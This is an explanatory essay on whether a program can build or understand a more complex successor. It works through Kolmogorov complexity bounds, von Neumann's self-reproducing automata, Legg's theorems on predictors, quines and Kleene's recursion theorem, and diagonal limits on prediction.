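# Can a system understand a more complex successor, and must it do so to improve itself?

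## What is being asked, and why might a more complex successor be out of reach?

A computer program self-modifies when it changes some or all of its own code. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine stores as data, so a program can in principle read its own instructions, edit them and start the edited version in its place. A system's successor is the program it writes or selects to replace itself. If each successor produces a better one, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement.

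The aim of building AI that improves itself is as old as the field. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write an intelligent program by hand, so he proposed writing a "child machine" and educating it. Five years later, the organisers of the Dartmouth conference included self-improvement in their list of seven problems to study, according to J. Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007). Parts of the work are now routine. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases where people have used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, multiply matrices more efficiently, help write the code of new AI systems and run experiments that improve them. Leading AI companies increasingly talk about letting AI design its own successor.

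One objection is that no system could improve itself very far, because it would have to understand something more complex than itself. This objection has four premises, and each raises a separate question.

1. A better successor is more complex than the system that makes it. (Can a program build a successor more complex than itself, and must a better one be more complex?)
2. A system cannot understand what is more complex than itself. (Can it contain a complete model of itself or of its successor? If it cannot, can it still know that the successor is better?)
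3. Nobody can deliberately design what they do not understand. (Can a system improve itself one part at a time, without a model of the whole? What if the behaviour depends on how all the parts interact?)
4. The only alternative to deliberate design is evolutionary improvement, which means making variants without knowing which will be better, testing them and keeping the best. (Is blind variation and testing really all that remains?)

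If all four premises hold, a self-modifying program can improve only as species do. The argument fails if any one of them is false. It also requires "complex" and "understand" to keep the same meaning throughout, and here it is weaker than it looks. A better successor is more complex in the loose sense that it can do more, while a long program is more complex in the sense that it takes more room to store. If the first premise relies on the loose sense and the second on length, the conclusion doesn't follow.

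### What "complex" means

Complexity can be defined exactly. The algorithmic complexity of a string x, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Programs are themselves strings of bits, so they also have a Kolmogorov complexity. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, which hardly matters for long strings.

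A file of a million zeros is as long as a file that records a million flips of a fair coin, with 0 for tails and 1 for heads. The first file has a tiny K, because the one-line program "print 0 a million times" produces it, and the number one million takes only 20 bits to write down. The second almost certainly has no program much shorter than the file itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program that saves more than c bits. With c = 10, fewer than one in a thousand files of a million coin flips can be shortened by more than ten bits.

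K differs greatly from the ordinary idea of complexity, because it ignores how long the shortest program runs and is highest for random noise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI, gives an extreme example in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He guesses that the laws of physics might take only about 500 bits to write down. If a program of that length could simulate the whole universe, then K of the universe, with every civilisation in it, would be about 500 bits. K of the Earth alone would be far higher, because a program that prints just the Earth must also specify where in the universe to find it.

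The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a different quantity in his December 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois on machines that build machines. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), the book that came out of those lectures, he called it "complication," meaning how involved an object's purposive operations are, regardless of how involved the object itself is. A million coin flips have no complication because they do nothing. Von Neumann conceded that nobody knew how to measure it, so he counted elementary parts as the crudest possible standard.

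The first premise is close to a truism if complexity means von Neumann's complication, because a "better" successor is roughly one that can do more difficult things. If complexity means K, the premise is a substantial claim about program length and may well be false.

### What "understand" means

"Understanding" is at least as ambiguous, and can mean description, prediction, assurance or explanation. A mechanic has a description of a car engine if she has the complete workshop drawings, with every part and dimension. She has prediction if she can tell the owner that the engine will stall on the first cold morning. She has assurance if she knows that the engine has a certain property, such as never turning faster than 6,000 revolutions a minute because a limiter cuts the fuel at that speed, even though she can't say how fast it will be turning at noon tomorrow. She has explanation if she can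 trace a loss of power to a leaking valve and say how the leak lowers the pressure in the cylinder.

In practice, a person can have one of these without the others. An apprentice may learn from experience that this engine stalls in the cold without knowing why. The clerk who files its drawings has a full description of it but may understand nothing else about engines.

The same four senses apply to a program and its successor. A description is the successor's full code. Prediction means foreseeing its outputs, assurance means knowing that it has some property, such as being better at a given task, and explanation means knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A system that has just written its successor already has a description, if it has room to store one. Even a complete description of oneself involves no paradox, since programs called quines print their own full text. Predicting what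 a program will do is much harder, because often the only way to find out is to run it.

So the second premise combines four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. At first sight, assurance is the one a self-modifying system can't do without, because it should have good grounds to think a successor is better before handing over to it. How much prediction or explanation those grounds require is an open question.

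### Where the worry came from

In 1949, von Neumann described the difficulty to an audience as a conflict between two states of mind, each of which makes its own conclusion seem obvious. Organisms reproduce, and over evolutionary time simple ones have had far more complex descendants. Machines give the opposite impression, since a machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it cuts. If an automaton A can build an automaton B, it seems that A must contain a complete description of B and the rules for carrying out the construction. A would then be more complex than B, and complexity would decrease with each generation. Von Neumann called this tendency "degenerative", but argued that it holds only below a critical size, which he guessed to be in the millions of parts, and that larger automata could build others more complex than themselves.

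The machine half of his clash concerns only description. It does not require A to predict what B will do or explain how B works. This worry is narrower than the one in the second premise and easier to express mathematically.

A few years later, in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby (1956) considered the related objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. He thought this plausible enough to need a careful answer. Medieval engineers, he supposed, must have reasoned in the same way that no machine could deliver more work than a man put into it. Yet one stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running without violating the conservation of energy, because his small effort releases a much larger store of energy.

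Selection can also work in two stages. A man who wants a plumber and knows only two makes a one-bit choice between them. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among the 50,000 others in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. The second selection is far larger than the first but follows from it automatically. Ashby had built a machine on this principle, the homeostat, from four interacting boxes with a needle on each. If the needles did not settle at the centre, the machine drew new internal settings from a random table of about 300,000 combinations until they did. Ashby had fixed the condition for success without foreseeing which settings would meet it.

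This answers the critic well, since it shows that a designer's understanding does not limit what the machine can find. But it does not resolve the dilemma. The homeostat found its settings by random variation and testing, which is the evolutionary route, and its designer understood the combination that worked no better afterwards.

By the time Hall wrote, after half a century of attempts, many people in AI and cognitive science spoke of the "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of thinking that a machine could improve itself without bound. Hall granted that the record supported them. Programs that learned from experience could do so only within a predefined area, and general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. The two programs that came closest to real self-improvement, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, seemed to work well at first but then stopped making progress. Genetic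 programming, which produces programs by variation and selection, reached the same limit.

Hall gave two further arguments for the doubters' side. The first is that no known animal improves itself without limit. A chimpanzee will never build even a chimp-level AI, and human learning mostly levels off after childhood. The second is that every usable learner has limited reach because of its inductive bias, the assumptions it needs before it can generalise from data. Strong assumptions make learning fast but narrow, while weak ones leave the learner unable to solve sizeable problems.

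Hall contrasted all this with a hypothetical threshold he called universality, a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He distinguished this threshold from speed. Ten years of hardware progress at the pace he assumed would let a human-level program read a book in one second, but it would still be the same program. He also linked the threshold to von Neumann, crediting him with the phrase "complexity barrier" and tracing his studies of self-reproduction to a search for machines that could get past that barrier. Hall observed that biological evolution faced the same problem as AM, since each new structure enlarges the space the search must cover. Evolution should therefore have stalled at single-celled life, but it did not.

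Hall was most persuaded by the example of the scientific community. A single scientist has a slow memory, a short life and fixed habits of thought, and may get permanently stuck in a wrong theory. Science as a whole has replaced one framework after another and shows no sign of reaching a limit, because its members have different biases and the community can search among them until one fits. If engineers can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them, so Hall concluded that universality is possible and that the scientific community is already an example. He also found reason for calm, since unlimited self-improvement would need many machines at the level of research scientists, which would make any takeoff slower than people feared. He expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but events have gone the other way.

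The scientific community is strong evidence against the third premise, since science produces results that no single member could have designed or fully grasped. It is weaker evidence that improvement has no limit. The fact that nobody has yet seen an upper bound is little reason to think there is none. Also, scientists have so far greatly improved their theories and instruments but left their brains much the same, whereas a program that rewrites itself would be changing the equivalent of the brain.

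Two years after Hall's article, the worry appeared in nearly its present form on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. On 22 May 2009, Roko (2009), in *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, asked how to convince the public that AI could be dangerous. In the comments, a user whose name the site no longer shows suggested that AI might be one of the things we cannot understand. The user argued that nobody was coming up with a simple theory of the whole brain, only of parts of it, so we might build AI by copying the brain's machinery half blindly. Such an AI would be no better able than we are to understand how it works, and would improve itself "with random tweaks only".

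Nick Tarleton replied that an AI need not resemble a brain. Designers could start from a formal theory of how a general intelligence ought to work, one simple enough for humans to understand, and so for the AI too once it became smart. He also called it a huge leap to conclude that we will never understand intelligence because we don't yet have a simple theory of the brain. The commenter partly conceded, saying that our trouble understanding the brain is evidence about minds in general, "although very weak", because the brain is the only mind we have to study.

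Tarleton's point about the brain is sound. Evolution built the brain without labels and out of tissue that is hard to inspect, whereas a program's code can be read. But he was describing a kind of AI that nobody had built. Today's neural networks get their abilities from training, which sets billions of numbers that no one chose by hand. In that respect, they are closer to the commenter's half-blind copy than to Tarleton's worked-out theory.

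Another user, thomblake, accepted the commenter's picture but denied that it was bleak. In thomblake's view, a system could make small random changes to itself, find the best and adopt them much faster than anyone could do with humans, and the gains could still build on one another. The commenter thought this was far weaker than the explosive self-improvement people on the site had in mind, and added that a variant can pass its tests and still go mad, or reveal a bug, long after the change. In response, thomblake said the same is true of deliberate alterations. The commenter's last reply was that Yudkowsky's style of self-improvement is supposed to rely on alterations formally proven to be good. This is the strictest form of the demand for assurance, and nobody in the thread offered such a proof.

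## Can a program build a successor more complex than itself, and must a better one be more complex?

If a program could never build anything more complex than itself, and every better program had to be more complex, self-improvement would be impossible and the dilemma's other three premises wouldn't matter. The first claim is close to a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, but the theorem covers only programs that get no information from outside. The second claim is false for ordinary kinds of improvement, though it holds for one extreme kind of ability that no practical system needs.

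### How much complexity a closed program can add

A closed program is deterministic and receives no input and no random bits after it starts. Suppose that a closed program p prints the text of a successor q. Then anyone can produce q by running the shortest program that prints p, and then running p. The instruction "run this program, then run whatever it prints" has a fixed length of c bits, which depends on the programming language but not on p or q. The whole recipe is K(p) + c bits long. K(q) is the length of the shortest recipe for q, so it cannot exceed the length of this one:

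K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

The bound holds however cleverly p is written and however long it runs. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the one that scores highest in some competition. The winner may look far more intricate than anything in the first generation, but its K is at most that of the program plus the constant, because the program fully specifies the winner.

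The constant is small, but the result is false without it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) repeats the claim that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, which is false if taken literally. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample in 2008 on SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined a machine that builds a copy of itself with a serial number one higher. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some descendant must be more complex than the first. The parent of the earliest such descendant is no more complex than the first machine, so it built a machine more complex than itself. McCabe (2008) accepted the proof in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* but thought it beside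 the point, because the general bound still keeps any such increase small.

It might seem that a long line of successors could add c bits each time and so grow without limit. But there is a shorter recipe for the nth successor pₙ: start with the first program p₀, replace it with its own output n times, and print the result. This recipe needs only p₀, the number n and some fixed instructions, so

K(pₙ) ≤ K(p₀) + K(n) + c

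where c is now a slightly different constant. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

Suppose p₀ is a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes, and no shorter program prints it. Writing one billion in binary takes 30 bits, or about 41 with the end marked. The billionth successor therefore has a K of at most 1,000,041 bits plus the constant. If the constant is a thousand bits, a billion generations add at most about 0.1 percent, nearly all of it from the constant. The generation number would contribute a thousand bits only after about 10²⁹⁵ generations. De Blanc's machines grow at almost exactly the permitted rate, since the billionth contains a 30-bit serial number, but this doesn't make them better at anything.

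The bound K(q) ≤ K(p) + c limits only programs that take no input. If p reads a string x before it prints q, a description of q may also have to include x, so the bound becomes K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits. Even if nine tenths of it is redundant, a million-bit program that reads a gigabyte can have a successor with a complexity of about 801 million bits. Random bits have the same effect. A program that flips n coins and copies the results into its successor will almost certainly raise K by nearly n bits. McCabe thought that any real device takes in so much complex input that the issue is moot. He is right about today's AI systems, which learn from enormous amounts of data.

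### What Mahoney's logarithm bounds

Yampolskiy also reports a result by Matt Mahoney, another member of the SL4 list, that sounds more discouraging. A few days before McCabe's reply, Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents work out for themselves how to improve. He excluded genetic algorithms that use an external test to select among random changes, and simulations in which agents receive outside advice. He then wrote his own definition.

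In Yampolskiy's account of Mahoney's proof, a goal is a function G that gives every number a score. A program has that goal if the number it prints scores higher the longer it runs. A program is recursively self-improving if it prints a successor that does better on G, which prints a better one, and so on forever. Mahoney proved that the algorithmic complexity of the nth program is at most of order log n. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that the sequence can gain very little knowledge in practice.

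The proof is sound, since it gives the same logarithm as the derivation above, with the complexity of the first program included in the constant. But it bounds only the length of the shortest description of the nth program's text, not the program's score. Suppose the goal is to print a large number, and the ith program prints i × t when it has t steps to run. Each program can print the text of the next program by adding one to i, and each scores higher than the one before. The scores rise without limit, while K grows only by the number of bits needed to write i.

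The result also covers less than the phrase "self-improvement" suggests. In a later message, which *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) reproduces in full, Mahoney explained that self-improvement in his sense uses no external information that was absent at the start. He excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. He also conceded that his definitions don't distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program whose output improves when it runs for longer. So the gain in "knowledge" is small only if knowledge means facts that couldn't be computed from the first program in any amount of time.

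### The text of a program and its behaviour

So far, K has measured the complexity of a program's text. We can also measure the complexity of its behaviour, as the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The two measures can differ enormously. Adding a million random bits in a comment, which the computer ignores, raises the K of the text by about a million bits but doesn't change the behaviour.

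A successor's behaviour can also look far more complex than its parent's without violating the bound. Imagine a program that plays noughts and crosses but has a ten-million-bit chess program stored in its text, which it prints when asked for its successor. A few thousand bits might be enough to describe the parent's play, while describing the successor's might take millions. The bound still holds because the chess program was in the parent's text all along.

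This example resembles von Neumann's automata above the critical size, which he argued could build others more complex than themselves. His construction has three working parts: a constructor that builds any machine from a written description, a copier for descriptions, and a controller that runs the other two. Suppose someone gives this automaton a description of all three parts plus an extra device D. The automaton builds a machine with the three parts and D, copies the description, and puts the copy inside the new machine. The offspring has more parts than its parent and can do whatever D does, which its parent could not.

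K has not risen beyond the usual constant, because the parent already carried the description of D. The increase is in what von Neumann called complication, which depends on what an automaton can do, so his claim doesn't conflict with the theorem. McCabe similarly notes that a billion personal computers are hardly harder to describe than one but can do vastly more work. Von Neumann's construction shows that a machine can build something more capable than itself once it has the plans. It doesn't show how the machine would get plans for a useful D, which is its weakness as a response to the dilemma.

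*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) revives the idea of a threshold, but one based on introspection rather than size. It conjectures that a system can keep modifying itself only if its first self-improving program has a particular self-referential design, and compares this condition with von Neumann's. Because the condition concerns how a program is organised, a bound on the program's length is not evidence for or against the condition. The claim is so far only a conjecture within one formal model.

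### Does a better program need more complexity?

Anton (@atroyn on Twitter) used the bound to argue that recursive self-improvement is self-contradictory. He equated intelligence with the ability to predict the world. In his argument, a program p₁ of complexity k₁ writes a more intelligent program p₂ of complexity k₂. He assumed that a more intelligent program must be more complex, so k₂ is greater than k₁. But p₁ prints p₂, so p₁ is a description of p₂, and k₂ cannot be greater than k₁.

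A better successor need not be more complex. Consider a program that multiplies whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 but gives wrong answers for a thousand pairs, scattered at random among the million possible pairs. The rule for multiplication is short, but recording which thousand pairs are wrong takes about 11,400 bits, and recording the wrong answers takes additional bits. If the program writes a successor without the errors, the successor is better and its Kolmogorov complexity, K, is at least 11,000 bits lower. Errors add complexity because a program can be wrong in far more ways than it can be right, and specifying one of those ways takes information. Any program that people write or train is likely to contain plenty of such information, so it has room to improve while getting simpler.

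Anton's argument works better if p₁ is the shortest program that predicts at least as well as it does. A better predictor p₂ would also meet that standard, so it couldn't be shorter. Together with the bound, this gives k₁ ≤ k₂ ≤ k₁ + c. The successor's complexity must fall within a very narrow range, but there is no contradiction. We also have no reason to expect a real program to be the shortest of its kind, and no general way to check, because no algorithm can compute K.

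The argument is partly right, because some facts can only come from observation. If someone flips a coin out of sight, a program can't find out how it landed by modifying itself or writing a cleverer program. But this doesn't rule out self-improvement, since a program can still draw more conclusions from the facts it has, draw them faster, and choose better which new facts to look for.

Yudkowsky had encountered the same mistake in 2008, in an argument based on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it in every case. A similar proof shows that if a solver is right about all programs up to a certain size, that size can exceed the solver's own complexity by at most a small constant. Some people concluded that a program must take in complexity from outside to extend its mathematical reach, and that a closed system therefore cannot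 improve.

Yudkowsky called this argument a non-sequitur. The proof shows that greater complexity is necessary for solving more cases, but the argument treats it as sufficient. A program that takes in "a bucket of random bits" has a higher K but solves nothing new. The limit is also far above what real solvers could reach. A Turing machine's size is its number of internal states, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would be astonished if any 500-state machine could solve the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states. A program so far below its limit can improve a great deal without becoming more complex.

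Yudkowsky then turned the comparison around. Suppose that a person spends a few months writing a 400-bit program that simulates an entire universe, and has unlimited computing power to run it. Life evolves inside, then intelligence, then a civilisation that does science for trillions of years. The civilisation's K is about 400 bits, enormously lower than the programmer's. If K measured ability, the programmer would be the greater mathematician. Yudkowsky accepted that even such a civilisation has limits. For example, he didn't expect any closed mind to work out the busy-beaver number for 100 states, which is the largest number of steps that a 100-state Turing machine can take before it stops. A limit that high leaves enormous room for improvement.

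### Why running time matters

Yampolskiy gives a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve problem X, then modifies itself so that it can. The modification was part of the process of solving X, so the program could solve X from the beginning, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof depends on what "can solve" means. If it means that the program would eventually reach a solution, given unlimited time and counting all its successors' work as its own, then a closed program never gains ability. Yudkowsky mocked this way of crediting the maker with everything its product does as the view that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist." People rarely use "can solve" in this sense. By the proof's reasoning, a chess program that loses to a champion today could never beat one after a month of practice against itself.

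K also ignores how long a program runs. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. If its random choices come from a fixed formula, the whole process is deterministic. The same program can then produce the player after one game of practice or after a hundred million, with only the number of games changed, and that number takes about 27 bits to write down. K is therefore nearly the same for both players, even though the first moves almost at random and the second is stronger than any human.

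Two other measures distinguish these players. The time-bounded complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The logical depth of x, introduced by the physicist Charles Bennett, is roughly the number of steps that the shortest program for x takes to print it. A file of a million zeros and a file of a million coin flips differ greatly in K, but both have little depth, because the shortest program for each prints it quickly. The strong Go player has low K but great depth, because the short program that produces it must play a hundred million games first.

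The bound on a successor's complexity fails if we count only programs that finish within a time limit. The recipe for q includes running p, so if p takes a month to build q, the recipe takes at least a month too. If the limit is one minute, the shortest program that prints q in time may be nearly as long as q itself. A closed program can therefore build a successor whose time-bounded complexity is far higher than its own. It can also build a much deeper successor if it runs for long enough, because no quick computation turns a shallow object into a deep one. No theorem limits the successor's depth in the way that its K is limited. Depth is also closer than K to what people mean when they call a program or an organism complex.

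*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) works out a small example of the same gap between having information and having access to it. A list has 1,024 entries, all 0 except for a single 1 in an unknown position. The list completely determines that position, which carries 10 bits of information, but a searcher who has read only some of the entries may not know it yet. A searcher gains 5.5 bits on average after reading half of the list, and all 10 after reading the whole list. Reading more makes more of the list's information usable, even though the list itself doesn't change.

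### When more ability does require more complexity

One theorem ties ability to K directly, and it is the best support for the first premise. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that predict infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor reads the first bits of a sequence and guesses the next one. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and measured each predictor's complexity by the length of the shortest program that behaves the same way.

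Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the earlier bits, so p is wrong every time. The program that generates this sequence consists of p and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must be more complex than n, and so K(p) must be greater than n − c. Legg also showed that predictors with a complexity only slightly above n can learn all sequences of complexity up to n, so the bound is nearly exact.

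Together, this theorem and the bound on successors imply that if a closed program has a complexity of a million bits, not even its billionth successor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1.1 million bits. For this kind of ability, a better program must be more complex, and a closed program cannot build one that is much better.

Legg's second result applies to any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems) that can express the statement "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n." Beyond some value of n, the system cannot prove this statement about any predictor, although it is true of infinitely many. Otherwise a short program could search all possible proofs, stop at the first proof of such a statement and print the predictor in it. The program would need only the axioms, the search procedure and the number n, so its length would grow like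 log n. Yet the predictor it prints must have a complexity of about n, which is impossible once n is large. The argument is related to Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. Legg estimated that the cut-off is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of system, and concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

These theorems don't rule out ordinary improvement, because they concern predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can learn many sequences far more complex than itself. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that begins with a billion random bits and continues with zeros forever, even though the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is about a billion bits.

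The sequences that do require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program can produce the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. For n = 300, that allows about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than any physical computer could carry out. The predictor can therefore eventually learn any sequence that a feasible computation could generate, and a system that faces only such sequences will never meet one that requires a complex predictor.

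The small predictor is too slow to be useful in practice. To guess the next bit after seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. After 100 bits, a single guess takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. A successor that made equally good guesses in a second would be a huge improvement, but Legg's theorems would not distinguish between the two, because they concern only whether a predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

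Legg points out that his first theorem also holds for measures of complexity that take time into account. A fast predictor will therefore fail on some sequences that are only slightly slower to compute than its own guesses, and a predictor that can handle all of these sequences needs more computation. But a closed program can raise its successor's time-bounded complexity by running for longer, so with these measures the two results together no longer set an upper limit. The theorem about proof rules out proving that a predictor has an extremely general ability, but it doesn't rule out proving that a successor gives the same answers as its predecessor in half the time.

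### Information from outside

Two papers of 2026 use the conservation of information to argue about AI more directly. Zenil and colleagues start from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let M be some unknown mechanism in the world, D the observations that a learner has of it, B the learner's background knowledge, and Y whatever the learner computes from D and B. Then

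I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Computation cannot add information about M that the learner didn't have to begin with. This is the general form of the point about the hidden coin.

They then examine what happens when a language model learns from text that an earlier model has generated. Let Q be the earlier model's distribution over texts and R the successor's. If engineers train the successor to predict Q's output, its expected error is

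H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term is the entropy of Q's output, which the successor cannot change. The second measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when the two are the same. Perfect training therefore yields an exact copy of the earlier model, and nothing in the procedure makes a deviation from that copy an improvement. In the simplest version, each generation consists of N random samples from the previous one, and diversity, measured as the chance that two random draws differ, shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N each time. With N = 100, about 37 percent of the original diversity is left after a hundred generations.

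The calculation is correct, but it applies only to pure imitation, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge. They describe their thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. Improvement needs some criterion that doesn't come from the model's current output. In Go, the rules determine who has won, even if the program generates every game itself. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, and timing new code shows whether it runs faster. Such criteria can be very short. The rules of Go fit into a small program, so a closed system can contain them from the start and improve for a long time without new information. The conservation of information therefore doesn't distinguish systems that can improve from those that can't.

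The theorems don't support the forecast in the paper's subtitle, that self-improvement and the singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis." Symbolic model synthesis here means building and testing explicit models such as programs, equations or causal theories, and a neural network that does this counts. Zenil and colleagues write that developers of the most advanced AI already use such methods, and name Fable and Astra as examples, so the subtitle's condition may already be partly met. Their measurements on 26 versions of smaller language models test how closely the models approach an ideal method of prediction, not whether they can improve themselves. Their more serious worry is that broad self-improvement would require a system to improve its own criteria too, and it could not then use any fixed set of rules to determine whether it had succeeded. This problem of assurance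 doesn't depend on the successor's complexity in bits.

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, measure the whole history of a system instead of its latest version. They accept that a successor may be simpler than its predecessor, for instance because it stores the same knowledge more compactly, but they expect the K of the complete record of versions, from the first to the nth, to grow in an open-ended intelligence. They assume that each new version adds at least a fixed amount of information that nobody could compute from the earlier ones, so the K of the record grows at least in proportion to n. But a closed program with fixed rules determines its entire history, so the K of that history can exceed the program's own by only about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant. Growth in proportion to n must eventually exceed this limit. If the program has a million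 bits and each version adds one new bit, this happens soon after the millionth version at the latest. Hegelich and colleagues conclude that no closed program with fixed rules can generate such a history.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. The assumption requires an unending supply of information that the program could not have computed, and a closed program cannot provide that because of the bound at the start of this section. Hegelich and colleagues don't show that a system needs such a supply to become more capable, and AlphaZero's progress at Go suggests that a system can improve a great deal without one. They also acknowledge that a short fixed program can produce patterns that look new forever to an observer inside them.

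The paper lists four things that could change over time to escape the limit: the system's language, its rules, its description of itself, and the external information available to it. The first three help only if the changes come from outside. When a closed program rewrites its own language or rules, its first version already determines the result. Connecting several closed programs doesn't help either, as the paper acknowledges, because together they are a larger closed program. The paper proposes an external memory of unlimited size, which would keep a group of agents from running out of states and repeating themselves. But a closed program with unlimited memory is still subject to the bound on K, so the memory adds new information only if something from outside writes to it. An AI system that reads the news, runs experiments or talks to people receives outside information all the time,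 so the theorem does not apply to it.

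## Can a system contain a complete model of itself or of its successor?

The dilemma's second premise is that a system cannot understand anything more complex than itself. Some people doubt that a system can fully understand even itself. A finite system can contain a complete description of itself. Their doubt is closer to the truth about prediction, though not for the reason they give. They argue that a complete model of a system would have to include a model of that model, and so on forever, so no finite system has room for one.

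### Storing a complete description

As mentioned earlier, a quine prints its own full text. Two English sentences can do the same:

Write the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who obeys the first sentence ends up with exactly these two sentences. The quoted sentence is data, and the unquoted one is an instruction that uses the data twice. Writing the data without quotation marks reproduces the instruction, and writing it with them reproduces the data. There is no regress because the quotation has to describe only the instruction, and adding quotation marks is enough to rebuild the quotation itself. Von Neumann's self-copying automaton uses its description in the same two ways.

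A program can't store a literal copy of itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that a finite text cannot contain itself as a proper part, because a proper part is always shorter than the whole. A quine instead stores one half of itself and rebuilds the other. Every working part appears once as code and once as data, so turning a million-bit program into a quine increases its length to about two million bits. Its Kolmogorov complexity rises by at most a constant, because a short program can produce the second half from the first.

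Printing is only one thing a program can do with its own text. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can do anything with its own text that it could do with any other text. To state this exactly, let Q be any program that takes two inputs. Then there is a program p such that, for every input y,

p(y) = Q(p, y)

where the p on the right is the text of p. If Q prints its first input and ignores the second, p is a quine. If Q searches its first input for errors and prints a corrected version, p prints a corrected version of itself.

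The proof uses the quine's trick of applying a text to itself. Let S(a, b) be the text of a program that runs a with b as its first input. Let t be a program that takes x and y, computes the text S(x, x), and runs Q on that text and y. Let p be S(t, t). Running p on y means running t on t and y, which means running Q on S(t, t) and y. Since S(t, t) is p, running p on y gives Q(p, y).

A program can store a successor far more complex than itself as easily as any other file of the same size. It can also run one. An interpreter is a program that reads the text of another program and carries out its instructions one by one, and an interpreter of 100,000 bits can run a billion-bit program from a disk. The interpreter's K is at most about 100,000 bits, while the K of the stored program may be close to a billion. Similarly, a person with pen and paper can work through a calculation much too long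 to hold in the head.

If we count the disk as part of the system, the whole system is about as complex as the most complex thing it stores. The only remaining limit is storage capacity. A one-gigabyte disk cannot hold two gigabytes of coin flips, but a system can get a bigger disk without becoming smarter.

### Why no predictor works for every program

In a LessWrong discussion of quines, one user objected that a printout of every neuron in their brain would not give them full understanding of themselves, because somebody would still have to analyse it. Another replied that understanding anything in the outside world involves the same difficulty, so it is no special obstacle to self-understanding. The first user had quoted Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which software grows minds from coded seeds. In the passage, it is usually impossible to predict what an untried change to a seed will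 do. The only reliable method is to run every computation that the altered seed would run, which is "no different from going ahead and growing the seed, creating the mind, predicting nothing."

Egan was writing about a fictional kind of mind, but mathematicians have proved something close to this about programs in general. Suppose that someone has a predictor P. Given the text of any program, P always forecasts "yes" or "no", and whenever the program itself answers yes or no, the forecast is right. A diagonal argument shows that P cannot exist:

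1. Write a program D that starts by obtaining its own text, as Kleene's theorem allows.
2. D runs P on this text and gets a forecast of its own answer.
3. If the forecast is "yes", D answers no. If the forecast is "no", D answers yes.
4. D therefore always gives an answer, and P's forecast of it is always wrong.

D consists of P and a few fixed instructions, so its K exceeds P's by at most a constant. The predictor P therefore fails on a program hardly more complex than itself, and would fail in the same way however complex we made it. Legg's proof about sequence predictors uses the same construction.

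A second version of the argument is more relevant to real computers, which have limited time. Suppose P is right about every program that answers within t steps. D answers shortly after P finishes its forecast. If P took far fewer than t steps to forecast D, then D would answer within t steps, and P would be wrong about it. So P must take roughly t steps or more on D. A predictor with enough time can get D right by running it. This works on every program that stops, and no method that works on all of them is always much faster.

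A system that thinks for one minute can't foresee the answers of every possible successor that thinks for two minutes. It also can't always foresee its own decision if it can react to the forecast before deciding.

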